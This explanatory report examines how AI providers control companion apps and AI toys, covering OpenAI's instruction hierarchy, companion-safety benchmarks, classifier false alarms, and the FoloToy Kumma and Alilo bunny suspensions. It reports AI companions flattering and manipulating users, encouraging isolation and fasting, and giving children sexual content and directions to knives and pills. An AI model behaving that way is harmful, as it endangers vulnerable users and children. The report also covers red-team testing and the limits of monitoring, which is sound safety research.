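A provider that vets its customers can learn who they are, where they are based and what they say they plan to build. It can also ask for a plan to protect children and refuse customers who have none. Knowing a customer's identity matters most after a ban. Anthropic forbids banned customers to return under a new account, but a provider that knows only a customer's email address and card number will have trouble recognising one who does. FoloToy, a toy maker that OpenAI suspended in November 2025, was still advertising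 GPT-5.1 when PIRG wrote its report, though OpenAI said the suspension remained in force. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have opened another account under a different name, but it may also have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models or falsely advertising GPT-5.1.

Providers have a much harder time vetting what deployers do after approval. A deployer can describe a homework helper, get approval and turn it into a romantic partner the next day. Even an honest deployer may not know how its product will behave. According to The National, some of PIRG's sexual conversations with FoloToy's teddy bear lasted more than ten minutes. OpenAI's old registration form asked developers to make a recording of less than two minutes, which would almost certainly have missed those conversations.

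A full review of every app would also be expensive and slow, and it would most hurt small developers who cannot afford to build something and then wait. Cross has suggested that a provider should at least keep a list of customers who say they are making products for children. Some would lie, but the provider could still use the list to decide which accounts to watch more closely. False answers would also make enforcement easier. If a customer had declared that its product was for adults only, and the provider then found it selling a teddy bear for four-year-olds, the provider could close the account without having to argue about what the bear had said.

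## What can a provider see and steer once an app is running?

Once a deployer has an account, the provider can still influence the app in two main ways. It can train the model to refuse certain things regardless of the deployer's instructions, and it can monitor the text that passes through its servers. Training affects every conversation, including those nobody checks, but the model can respond only to what appears in the text it receives. Monitoring can reveal patterns across thousands of conversations, though it also produces many false alarms.

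### Whose instructions the model follows

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave in ChatGPT and through the API. Instructions from OpenAI, the deployer and the user can conflict, so OpenAI sorts them into five levels of authority:

- Root: fixed OpenAI rules that nobody can override in a conversation.
- System: rules that only OpenAI can change, for example for one product or age group.
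- Developer: the deployer's instructions, plus some defaults that the deployer can change.
- User: the user's instructions, plus defaults that the user or deployer can change by saying so explicitly.
- Guideline: defaults that give way even to a hint. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has thereby allowed swearing.

Suppose a deployer wants to create Mia, a sarcastic girlfriend character. The table lists what the deployer could change under the October 2025 version.

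| Behaviour | Level of OpenAI's rule | Can the deployer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, slang and swearing | Guideline | Yes, by describing the character |
| Telling only the truth (Mia has an invented childhood) | User | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| Avoiding insults | User | Yes, with an explicit instruction, but not for hateful content about protected groups |
| Cautious answers on medical, legal and financial matters | Developer | Yes, though the usage policies still apply |
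| No explicit sexual content | System | No |
| No flirting first, and no undermining of the user's other relationships | Root | No |
| No encouragement of self-harm, delusions or mania | Root | No |

The rule on sexual content is stricter than OpenAI's usage policies, which do not ban erotica for adults. In the rule's example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should write a version without explicit detail. The rule makes an exception for artistic contexts, but the example suggests that it is narrow. OpenAI said in the same document that it was exploring ways to let developers and users generate erotica in "age-appropriate contexts". A deployer could therefore comply with every written policy and still find that the model will not write explicit sexual content.

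Romance is harder to classify. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user says they feel a little lonely tonight. The model may offer to talk, but it should not reply that it wishes it could hold the user and that talking to them makes it happy. Many romantic companion apps sell that kind of reply. The rule is against "proactive flirtation", so the model may have more freedom if the user begins the romance. But Mia should not flirt first just because the deployer told her to. She also should not encourage the user to give up on their friends. OpenAI's usage policies would cover such encouragement only if it counted as manipulation or exploiting a vulnerability.

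OpenAI gives deployers broad latitude within these limits, reasoning that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. That argument works for apps that refuse too many requests, but not for an app that flatters lonely people, because the flattery may make it more competitive.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, ranks instructions in a similar way. Anthropic sets the outer limits, deployers can adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users can adjust it within what the deployer allows. A deployer can give Claude another name and personality, but cannot make it deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, or stop it from giving basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that deployers can override, and relies on its usage policies to deal with deployers who use this to deceive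 people.

OpenAI can also steer a running app without retraining the model. It may insert its own system messages into an API conversation, and the deployer may not know about them. Deployers can send the model a conversation history containing replies it never wrote. A deployer could, for example, invent weeks of flirting by Mia. The invented replies have no authority in OpenAI's ranking of instructions, but a language model tends to continue in the style of the text it receives.

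### How well trained limits hold

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully follow these rules. Training can lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with one, or fail to cover an unusual situation.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how ten models behave as companions. Each model received a card with a character's name, personality and relationship to the user. A second model played the user, with a detailed background and a recent event to talk about, and pushed the companion towards a particular harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or encouraging self-harm. The companion model was not told what was being tested. A third model judged whether the companion had behaved that way.

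The researchers ran 1,300 such situations at four conversation lengths. On average, the companions behaved unsafely in 9.8% of conversations when they gave one reply and in 28.1% when they gave seven. In only about 16% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations did the companion fail in its first reply, so a provider that tests its model with single questions would miss most of these failures.

The differences between models were much larger than the effect of length. The figures below are averages over the four lengths, for six of the ten models.

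| Model | Provider | Unsafe conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 43.2% |

All the models received the same kind of character card and ran without a deployer's filters, so the differences come mainly from how providers trained them. A deployer that moved from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.6 Luna might get a much safer character without rewriting its system prompt, and OpenAI could force that move by retiring the older model.

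The percentages don't show how often ordinary users encounter harm, because the simulated users were trying to cause it. Liao and colleagues simulated them with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had provoked more failures than any other model they compared for that role.

### Do OpenAI's rules for under-18s reach other companies' apps?

In December 2025 OpenAI updated its Model Spec with principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists topics that need extra care, including self-harm, romantic or sexualised role-play, body image, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Under the principles, the model should also encourage teenagers to build offline relationships and seek help from people they trust.

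OpenAI went further with ChatGPT for Teens, which it began rolling out on August 18, 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, the rules for minors now exclude all romantic language, and the chatbot should not call itself a friend.

These rules could apply to companion apps, since the Model Spec covers the API and OpenAI counts the under-18 principles among the hard rules that deployers cannot override. But they take effect only if the user is identified as a minor. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that ChatGPT relies on the age stated in the account, a verified age or an age-prediction system. When OpenAI announced age prediction, it said it would treat ChatGPT users of uncertain age as under 18.

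OpenAI announced this system for ChatGPT's consumer plans, not for the API, where it often doesn't receive the user's age. OpenAI notes that the model cannot detect whether an API application has an end user other than the developer. A 14-year-old who moves from ChatGPT to a companion app built on an OpenAI model may therefore lose most of the protection for minors, even if both use the same model.

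OpenAI's usage policies allow a companion for 15-year-olds, but applying the rules in full would stop it from calling itself a friend, and it would lose much of its purpose.

For other companies' products, OpenAI offers its optional teen-safety policies of March 2026. They are written as prompts, meaning plain-language instructions that a deployer can give to a model. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists the six topics in the first release:

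- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent role-play
- age-restricted goods and services.

The policies save a small deployer from writing its own definitions, but they leave out some of OpenAI's internal safeguards. The six topics do not include emotional dependence, one of the main worries about companion apps.

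### Recognising a child and doing something about it

A child's messages often contain clues to their age. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could estimate age from these clues and whether they acted on them. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. They wrote messages in the style of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with age-appropriate spelling mistakes, then asked the chatbot how old it thought the user was.

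When the messages stated an age, birthday or school year, the chatbots' estimates were 93% to 99% accurate. When the messages gave indirect clues, such as a question about adding up dimes and pennies, accuracy started at 19% and rose to 42% as clues accumulated.

All five companies barred under-13s from their services, though Google made an exception for accounts that parents supervise. None of the chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child. Some insisted that the user was not a child while answering in childish language.

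If a child states their age, the main obstacle is acting on it, not detecting it. Somebody has to build the step that blocks the account or asks for a parent. Figueira and colleagues built a simple working version on Google's Gemini API, which suggests that a deployer could do the same. Indirect clues about age are a weaker basis for action, because a system that is right less than half the time would misjudge many users.

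The audit covered the providers' own chatbots and predated ChatGPT for Teens. A provider faces a harder task with someone else's app. If the deployer doesn't send an ID for each user, the provider will have trouble connecting clues from the same person's separate chats.

### What monitoring can find

A provider can monitor an app's text with a moderation classifier, which can check a single message, a reply or a whole conversation. The provider can then block the reply, save the case for a reviewer or do nothing. Anthropic says it monitors API usage for violations of its policy and reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American body that receives such reports. Its guidance is written partly for developers it has notified about prohibited content, so a deployer may learn about a problem in its own app from the provider.

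A provider can also look for patterns across an account. A sudden rise in traffic, a high share of flagged messages or repeated attempts to get the same forbidden answer may reveal a problem that no single message shows. The model often has too little context to recognise misuse, and OpenAI mentions monitoring for unusual activity as one precaution. User IDs help the provider tell a troublesome user from a troublesome app, since flagged messages from many different people suggest that the problem is the app.

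A provider can review a user's relationship with a companion only as far back as it keeps their conversations. If it deletes them after 30 days, and a mother complains in December about a character her son has been talking to since spring, it could read only the last month. Keeping conversations longer would help it investigate, but would also mean storing more intimate conversations from people who may never have heard of the provider.

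Marketing takes place outside the conversation. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that some AI toys labelled for ages 13 and over were cuddly and colourful, and that their advertising featured children aged 3 to 8. A provider that asked only for the product's age rating would find it reassuring. To notice the mismatch, someone at the provider would have to look at the advertisements.

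A provider also can't rely on complaints. In a Common Sense Media survey of parents whose children use AI toys, only 4% said the toy had said something inappropriate, and a third were unsure.

### What a flagged chat means

In a hypothetical example, a provider checks 1 million companion chats, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful chats and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which would make it quite a good classifier.

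| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chats | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless chats | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged chats, or about 9%, are harmful. The classifier rarely flags a harmless chat, but there are so many harmless chats that false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than ten to one.

A human reviewer would have to read about 12 flagged chats to find one harmful one. At three minutes per chat, reading all the flagged chats would take one person about 547 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work. A large provider could do this, but the reviewer would spend most of the time reading harmless private conversations and would never see the 50 harmful chats that the classifier missed.

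Automatically suspending every user with a flagged chat would be a bad idea, since about 91% of the flags are wrong. When deciding whether to suspend a deployer, a provider can instead look at the share of an app's chats that the classifier flags. The classifier would flag 1% of chats in an app with no harmful ones, about 1.1% in the example app, and 5.7% in an app where 5% of chats were harmful.

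The provider could easily pick out the worst of these apps but could not reliably tell the other two apart. The rate of false alarms also varies between apps, and a horror role-play app will set off more than a homework helper. Flags are therefore more useful for choosing which accounts a person should examine than for cutting deployers off automatically. Blocking a single reply needs less certainty, because a mistake affects one message rather than the deployer's whole business.

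A second classifier could help. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 90% of the chats that both flagged would be harmful. But both classifiers are likely to wrongly flag some of the same harmless chats, such as a fictional sword fight, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### How accurate are detectors on companion chats?

The false-alarm rate for companion apps may be higher than the 1% in the example. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 general-purpose models as detectors on 2,123 Replika conversations that users posted on Reddit. The models had to sort each conversation into one of eight kinds of harm or mark it as harmless.

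The models wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the 465 harmless conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9% and GPT-5.4 flagged 26%. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, the provider in the example would flag nearly 91,000 chats, and only about 1% of them would be harmful.

Ordinary chats would probably produce fewer false alarms than this. Ren and colleagues tested 20 models on conversations that six of those models had already screened. At least four of the six had flagged each conversation as unsafe, so even the harmless ones tended to look suspicious. In one role-play, a man drags the user's character away screaming while the Replika's character slips out through the exit. Some models labelled this physical aggression. Such scenes are common in role-play, so a provider cannot dismiss them as rare exceptions.

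Manipulation was the hardest category to detect, while sexual content was comparatively easy. Even the best model was right only 75% of the time when it labelled a conversation as manipulative. "I'll miss you" can be kind or manipulative, depending on whether the character says it once or every time the user tries to leave.

One person assigned the final labels in this dataset, after seeing the models' predictions. Another annotator might have distinguished affection from manipulation differently.

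Dedicated moderation software has similar trouble. Liao and colleagues trained a detector on the failures they had found in companion conversations. It scored 68 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms across all categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, a general moderation model, scored about 37, even with a policy that matched the task. Their detector had the advantage of training on failures from the same benchmark, but the gap suggests that classifiers built for general harms miss much of what goes wrong in relationships.

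### Tests of finished products

Tests of real apps include everything the user encounters: the model, the deployer's instructions, the stored memories and any filters. Juneja and Lomidze tested Replika with nine simulated users, who represented people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, and an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. A clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the users.

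Each simulated user had a paid Replika account in boyfriend or girlfriend mode. They spent 40 exchanges getting to know the companion, and then raised risky subjects in scenarios of up to 15 turns. Across 1,674 exchanges, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful. The results varied greatly by subject:

- 62.5% of replies were harmful when a user with an eating disorder talked about compensating for having eaten.
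- 56.2% were harmful when a user with post-traumatic stress disorder talked about using alcohol or drugs to cope.
- 46.9% were harmful when a depressed user talked about withdrawing from other people.
- None were harmful when a depressed user expressed active suicidal thoughts.

Replika was rarely hostile. It agreed with or echoed the user in 90.9% of its replies and set a boundary in only 1.4%. When one user planned to go a day without food, Replika promised to support the plan. It told another user, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." OpenAI's rule on real-world ties would forbid the second reply, but the study doesn't identify Replika's model or whose rules applied to it.

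The overall figure of 15.2% is less certain than it looks. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and it agreed with human labels in 86.8% of the 250 exchanges checked. If about 15% of those were harmful, a labeller that called every reply harmless would have agreed with the human labels about 85% of the time. The large differences between subjects are more informative than the overall figure.

In the same procedure on Character.AI, 35.7% of replies across 1,586 exchanges were harmful. This doesn't show that Character.AI's models are worse than Replika's, because the two companies may also use different prompts, characters and filters. The good result on suicidal thoughts is equally hard to attribute, since the model may have learned in training to respond safely, or Replika's maker may have added a filter for the most obvious danger.

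Common Sense Media tested three AI toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, on accounts set to ages 6 to 13. Its researchers asked prepared questions and played freely with the toys. They judged 27% of the outputs unsuitable for children, including content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe role-play. All three toys had safeguards for sensitive topics. This percentage is not comparable with the one from the Replika study because the standard here was stricter, since a reply that is fine for an adult can be wrong for a six-year-old.

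Common Sense Media blames the toys' failures on models trained on adult content, to which companies then add child-safety layers. This is plausible, but the test included no toy with a child-specific model for comparison. A weak safety layer could produce the same failures even on a good model.

Other problems clearly come from the deployer rather than the model provider. Some toy companies encourage a child to bond with a toy and then limit free use to 30 hours a month.

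Separating the provider's contribution from the deployer's would require running the same conversations on the bare model, the model with the deployer's system prompt, and the finished product. If the bare model responded safely and the version with the prompt did not, the prompt would be the likely cause. A provider and a deployer could do this together in an afternoon. Outside researchers usually can't, because they don't have the prompt and often don't know which model the app uses.

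## What happened when providers cut developers off?

In November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of an AI teddy bear called Kumma, within about a day of a report that the bear discussed sexual fetishes and explained how to light matches. FoloToy put the bear back on sale ten days later. Although the case is unusually well documented, it is still unclear which model the bear used afterwards.

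### What PIRG heard from Kumma

*Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US PIRG Education Fund's annual toy safety report (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), describes tests of AI toys that companies market for children aged 3 to 12. One of the toys was Kumma, a plush bear that costs US$99. Its owner can use a web page to choose which company's model it runs on, and the default at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

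The researchers brought up "kink" themselves. Kumma explained it in detail and asked about the user's own preferences. In conversations lasting up to an hour, it also explained sex positions, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025), an AFP story. CP24 (2025) adds that the bear gave instructions for tying up a partner with a beginner's knot. It also described role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children, which the researchers had not mentioned.

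PIRG acknowledged that a child is unlikely to say "kink" to a teddy bear or ask the follow-up questions an adult would. The test therefore gives little evidence of how often children heard such things, but it does show that FoloToy's safeguards failed once someone raised the subject. The questions about household dangers are more realistic, since a five-year-old might well ask where the matches are. Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags.

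*OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that the bear's sexual conversations took place on GPT-4o, but that its advice on knives, pills and matches came from tests in which it ran on a Mistral model. Most accounts blame OpenAI's model for both. If the article is right, OpenAI's suspension removed the source of the sexual conversations but not of the dangerous advice. None of the coverage mentions any action by Mistral AI, whose usage policy would not apply if FoloToy was running one of the company's open models on its own or rented computers.

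### The suspension

PIRG published its report on Thursday, November 13. Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught* reports that by the next day OpenAI had told PIRG by email that it had suspended the developer for violating its policies.

OpenAI cut off FoloToy, which makes a talking toy bear, under a rule against using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old", according to an email from OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila to Veltman (2025), quoted in *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*. The people talking to the bear were adults, so OpenAI evidently applied the rule to what the product would do with a child. That is sensible, because otherwise OpenAI would have to wait until a child had the same conversation. But OpenAI's statement did not specify which of the bear's replies broke the rule, or what FoloToy would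 have to change to regain access, so other toy makers could not learn much from it.

OpenAI cut FoloToy off because of what its bear said, and did not stop serving toy makers in general. Veltman notes that OpenAI's technology was also in Loona, a robot pet, and that the first products from its partnership with Mattel would not be for children under 13.

Raila also said that OpenAI monitors developers and enforces its rules, but this suspension followed an outside report. OpenAI has not said whether its classifiers missed the conversations, whether they flagged them but nobody reviewed the account, or whether there were too few conversations to stand out. The product should have been fairly easy to recognise. In the match test, Kumma called the user "little buddy" and compared blowing out a match to blowing out a birthday candle, so its instructions presumably described the user as a child.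 If FoloToy sent OpenAI similar instructions, a search for system prompts that mention children or teddy bears might have found the company before PIRG did.

OpenAI told PIRG that it gives developers tools for detecting harmful content, but FoloToy said it used its own moderation system instead, according to Landymore in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*.

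The age of the model may have mattered too. In *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI told FOX Business that GPT-5 had become much more reliable in long conversations and that GPT-4o was no longer ChatGPT's default. So OpenAI had moved its own users to a newer model while a toy for young children still ran on GPT-4o by default. OpenAI could have required FoloToy to upgrade, which might have protected children better than a suspension if the suspension pushed FoloToy to a weaker model from another company. But an upgrade alone would have left FoloToy in charge of the bear just after its own filter had failed badly.

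### FoloToy's return to the market

FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then suspended sales of all its products and announced a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit". Sales resumed on November 24. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* quotes the company as saying it had completed "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules".

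FoloToy said it had strengthened its content moderation and deployed new safety rules through its cloud system. Landymore suspected that the overhaul was mostly a switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. Outsiders could not easily check, because the rules and the choice of model are both set on servers. This also meant that FoloToy could presumably have switched bears that families already owned to another model without touching the toys.

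FoloToy itself decided to halt sales. OpenAI could withdraw its models from the bear, but it had no power to take the bear off the market, and FoloToy already offered at least one other company's model.

In December 2025, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to FoloToy seeking the kind of detail that OpenAI's statement lacked. FoloToy replied that it used safeguards including "constrained interaction design", which limits the range and style of the toy's responses, and that it worked with the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. In a follow-up letter of February 11, 2026, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026), the senators asked why these safeguards had failed in PIRG's tests and how FoloToy had updated them since. They also asked whether TÜV Rheinland had ever tested an AI product before, which matters because a laboratory with long experience of testing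 toys for physical hazards may have no method for testing an hour-long conversation.

The letter has no direct question about which model the bear used. Its first question is which outside companies receive data from the toys, and the answer might have revealed the model anyway, because FoloToy would have to name any other company that ran it.

### Which model did Kumma use after the suspension?

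Reporters who looked at FoloToy's web pages within days of one another found three different accounts of which model its toys used. Gizmodo found a statement that the toys were "powered by GPT-4o", the model OpenAI had just cut off. Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1 listed in the portal where customers choose a model. AFP found that the bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

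| Date | Evidence | Model or platform |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | FoloToy's website, as Gizmodo found it | GPT-4o |
| Late November 2025 | FoloToy's customer portal, as Landymore found it | GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, among other options |
| November 27, 2025 | FoloToy's website, as AFP found it | A chatbot from ByteDance's Coze platform |
| March 2026 | FoloToy's advertising, as PIRG found it | GPT-5.1 |
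| March 2026 | OpenAI's reply to PIRG | FoloToy's access still revoked |

The first four rows come from what FoloToy told its customers. The mention of GPT-4o may have been outdated text. The reports of Coze and GPT-5.1 could both be true, since a chatbot platform like Coze can offer models from more than one company, but nobody has shown that Coze gave FoloToy access to OpenAI's models.

Reports that OpenAI restored FoloToy's access are based on two of FoloToy's web pages. Gizmodo inferred the restoration from a mention of GPT-4o, and Landymore inferred it from a menu in the portal. Landymore's headline presents the restoration as fact, but the article says only that OpenAI was "seemingly" allowing the access. Neither company answered Landymore's questions. In a December article on another toy, Landymore described FoloToy's Kumma as running OpenAI's latest models, without that qualification.

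OpenAI probably did not lift the suspension. Its reply in March is better evidence on this question, because lifting the suspension was OpenAI's decision. The bear may still have been using an OpenAI model by another route, and Landymore complained that OpenAI would not clarify whether it was.

OpenAI and PIRG could have tested whether the bear was still using OpenAI's API. PIRG would select GPT-5.1 in the portal, say an unusual sentence to the bear, and send OpenAI the sentence and the time. OpenAI could then search its recent API traffic for the sentence and, if it found a match, identify the account, whatever name it was under. If there was no match, FoloToy was probably not using an OpenAI model, though an open-weight one would not appear in that traffic either.

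### Alilo's bunny

A month after the Kumma report, PIRG found similar problems in the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy meant for children aged three and up that Amazon sold for $84.99. Alilo claimed that the toy ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of Kumma's default model.

The bunny took about 20 minutes to reach sexual topics, compared with ten for Kumma. One conversation that began with *Peppa Pig* and *The Lion King* ended with the bunny listing kinks, including bondage and "pet play", in what Landymore calls a "disarmingly professional and joyless adult voice". The bunny also gave tips on choosing a safe word and recommended a light riding crop.

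If the claim about the model was true, the bunny exposed children to the same sort of content that had just led OpenAI to suspend FoloToy's account. But OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo, so there was no known account to suspend. Here too, an unusual test sentence could have shown whether the bunny was reaching OpenAI through somebody else's account.

Some toys have no outside model provider. When WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, tested AI toys, engineers at the maker of the Miko Mini robot said its model was designed from scratch, not adapted from a general-purpose one. Given a risky prompt, the robot suggested that an adult could explain it better. If the robot had answered badly, only its maker could have changed or withdrawn the model.

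### Retailers can remove a toy whatever model it uses

In November 2026 the UK government, Amazon and eBay were investigating a plush chatbot bunny marketed for toddlers that had given sexualised replies (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*). The bunny was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. By December 3 Amazon had begun pulling many AI toys from its store and was introducing strict checks for new ones. Ulanoff compares the checks to the screening Amazon might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets (2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*).

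A retailer can stop selling a toy without knowing which model is inside, and changing the model would not put the toy back on sale. Anyone can check the retailer's website to see whether the toy has been removed. By contrast, anyone trying to verify OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy had to rely on statements from two companies that seemed to contradict each other.

Retailers have a different weakness, because a toy's maker can bypass them and sell directly. Kumma came back on sale through FoloToy's own online store, where Amazon's checks would not have applied.

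### What the public cases can and cannot establish

The table compares the two toys whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's models.

| | Kumma | Alilo Smart AI Bunny |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed model when PIRG tested it | GPT-4o by default, with other models available | GPT-4o mini |
| Who found the problem | PIRG | PIRG |
| Rule OpenAI cited | No exploiting, endangering or sexualising under-18s | Developers must keep minors safe and not expose them to age-inappropriate content (a general reply about toy makers) |
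| OpenAI's response | Suspended FoloToy | Said it had no direct relationship with Alilo |
| Time from report to suspension | About one day | No reported suspension |
| What the maker did next | Halted all sales, then resumed after about ten days | Not known |

An outside group found the problem both times. OpenAI acted quickly in the one case where it had a customer to suspend, which suggests that deciding what to do was not what took time. Kumma continued after the suspension, but it is not certain that changing models made this possible.

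Two toys are far too few to estimate how well enforcement works, and they are not a random sample. Both cases became public because a consumer group bought the toys, tested them and published the results. If a provider quietly cut off 50 companion apps in a year after its own monitoring flagged them, and cut off one more after a newspaper story, the public would know only about the last one. The provider would then appear to act only under outside pressure.

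Such quiet enforcement happens to some extent. Anthropic's child-safety guidance is partly for developers it has already notified about prohibited content, and neither providers nor developers have much reason to publicize a warning. The same bias affects what is known about which products survive a cutoff, because a toy bear's return to shops before Christmas makes the news again, but a small app's closure a week after losing its model gets no coverage.

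There seem to be no similar public cases involving Anthropic, Google, xAI or Mistral AI. This is somewhat surprising for Google, because it bans products for children, yet PIRG found toys advertised as using its models. Either some of the advertising was false, or Google acted without announcing it, or it did not act.

Enforcement statistics could distinguish between these possibilities, but only if providers counted deployers separately from individual users. In a total of banned accounts, one person who misused a chatbot counts the same as a companion app with 100,000 customers. A useful table would list how many deployers the provider warned, suspended and readmitted, what kind of product each one ran, and whether the problem was first detected by the provider's monitoring or reported from outside. No such breakdown appears to be public for companion apps or toys, though a provider could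 publish one without naming its customers.

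## What control is left when an app runs an open-weight model?

Once a company publishes a model's weights (the files of numbers that training produces), it cannot see how a deployer uses a downloaded copy, suspend the deployer or take the copy back. It can forbid certain uses in the licence, but most popular open-weight models have licences that forbid none, and courts may not enforce the restrictions in the rest. The maker still decides how to train the model before release, but after that the companies that run the model have most of the practical control.

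### Where the model runs

Alibaba cannot shut off Character.AI's downloaded copy of Qwen3-235B the way OpenAI could suspend FoloToy. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) acknowledges that developers who release weights cannot decommission the systems that others build with them. OpenAI has the same problem with its own open-weight models, which a deployer could download after losing its API account.

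An app can also use an open-weight model without downloading it. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its weights but also sells access through an API, and it can monitor and suspend API customers as any other provider can. A provider's control therefore depends on whose computers run the model.

| Where the model runs | Who handles the text, apart from the deployer | Who can cut off the model |
|---|---|---|
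| The maker's own API | The maker | The maker |
| Another company's API | That company | That company |
| Processors the deployer rents | The cloud host, though it doesn't need to read the text | The cloud host |
| The user's own computer | Nobody | Nobody |

The last row assumes the chat program also runs on the user's computer. SillyTavern, a chat interface for role-play, lets users connect their characters to an API or to a model they run themselves.

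### How much role-play uses open-weight models

The best available figures come from OpenRouter, the intermediary that many JanitorAI users rely on. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens on the service, and role-play made up about 52% of those open-weight tokens.

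Closed models' share of role-play tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late in the year, so open-weight models then handled roughly 58%. The share of open-weight models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%, which leaves about 15% for Chinese ones. However, the split between the two is uncertain because a caption in the study describes them as about equal, which contradicts these figures.

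OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount. It gave the researchers only the categories, so they could not read the conversations. The classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. In a companion app, those characters would often be the deployer's instructions, which probably makes role-play easy to recognise. But people with very private chats may be less willing to take the discount.

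"Role-play" is also much broader than companionship, and could include both a dungeon adventure and a long relationship with a virtual partner. Nearly 60% of role-play tokens were labeled as role-playing games, 15.6% as writers' resources and 15.4% as adult content.

The biggest gap in the data is traffic that never reaches OpenRouter, such as Tolan's requests to OpenAI and requests to models people run at home. Character.AI alone might handle more traffic than the whole sample. DigitalOcean reports that it handles a billion queries a day. If a tenth of those went to open-weight models and were as long as the typical request described earlier, they would total about 570 billion tokens a day. The ten largest open-model families on OpenRouter averaged about 86 billion tokens a day combined, for all purposes, over the study's 13 months.

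Newer figures are less specific to role-play. Two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a model called Hy4 flash topped OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* in early December 2026. The ranking counts all use of each model on OpenRouter, not just role-play, and doesn't label which models are open-weight.

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players like open models because these models often have fewer content filters. Price is another plausible reason. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models handle about 48% of OpenRouter's tokens, and finds that they account for about 15% of spending. On those figures, a token from a closed model costs about five times as much on average. The price difference matters especially to companion apps because their requests are long.

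### What the licences forbid

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 61.4% had permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, and only 21.2% had a use policy. Download counts don't show which models companion apps choose, but a deployer that wants a model without use restrictions has many to choose from.

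Permissive licences come from open-source software, where the standard definition doesn't allow a licence to restrict what the software is used for. The conditions in Apache 2.0 concern paperwork. Someone who passes on a copy must include the licence, mark any files they changed and keep the original notices, as *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. A deployer could meet all these conditions and still build an erotic companion with no age check.

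Meta, by contrast, makes a use policy part of Llama's licence. Klyman found in 2024 that the policy restricted sexual content only where it involved prostitution or sexual violence, so it did not prohibit an ordinary erotic companion for adults. It did prohibit content that promotes eating disorders. A companion that promised to support a user's plan to go a day without food, as Replika did in Juneja and Lomidze's tests, might therefore break Meta's rules if it ran on Llama.

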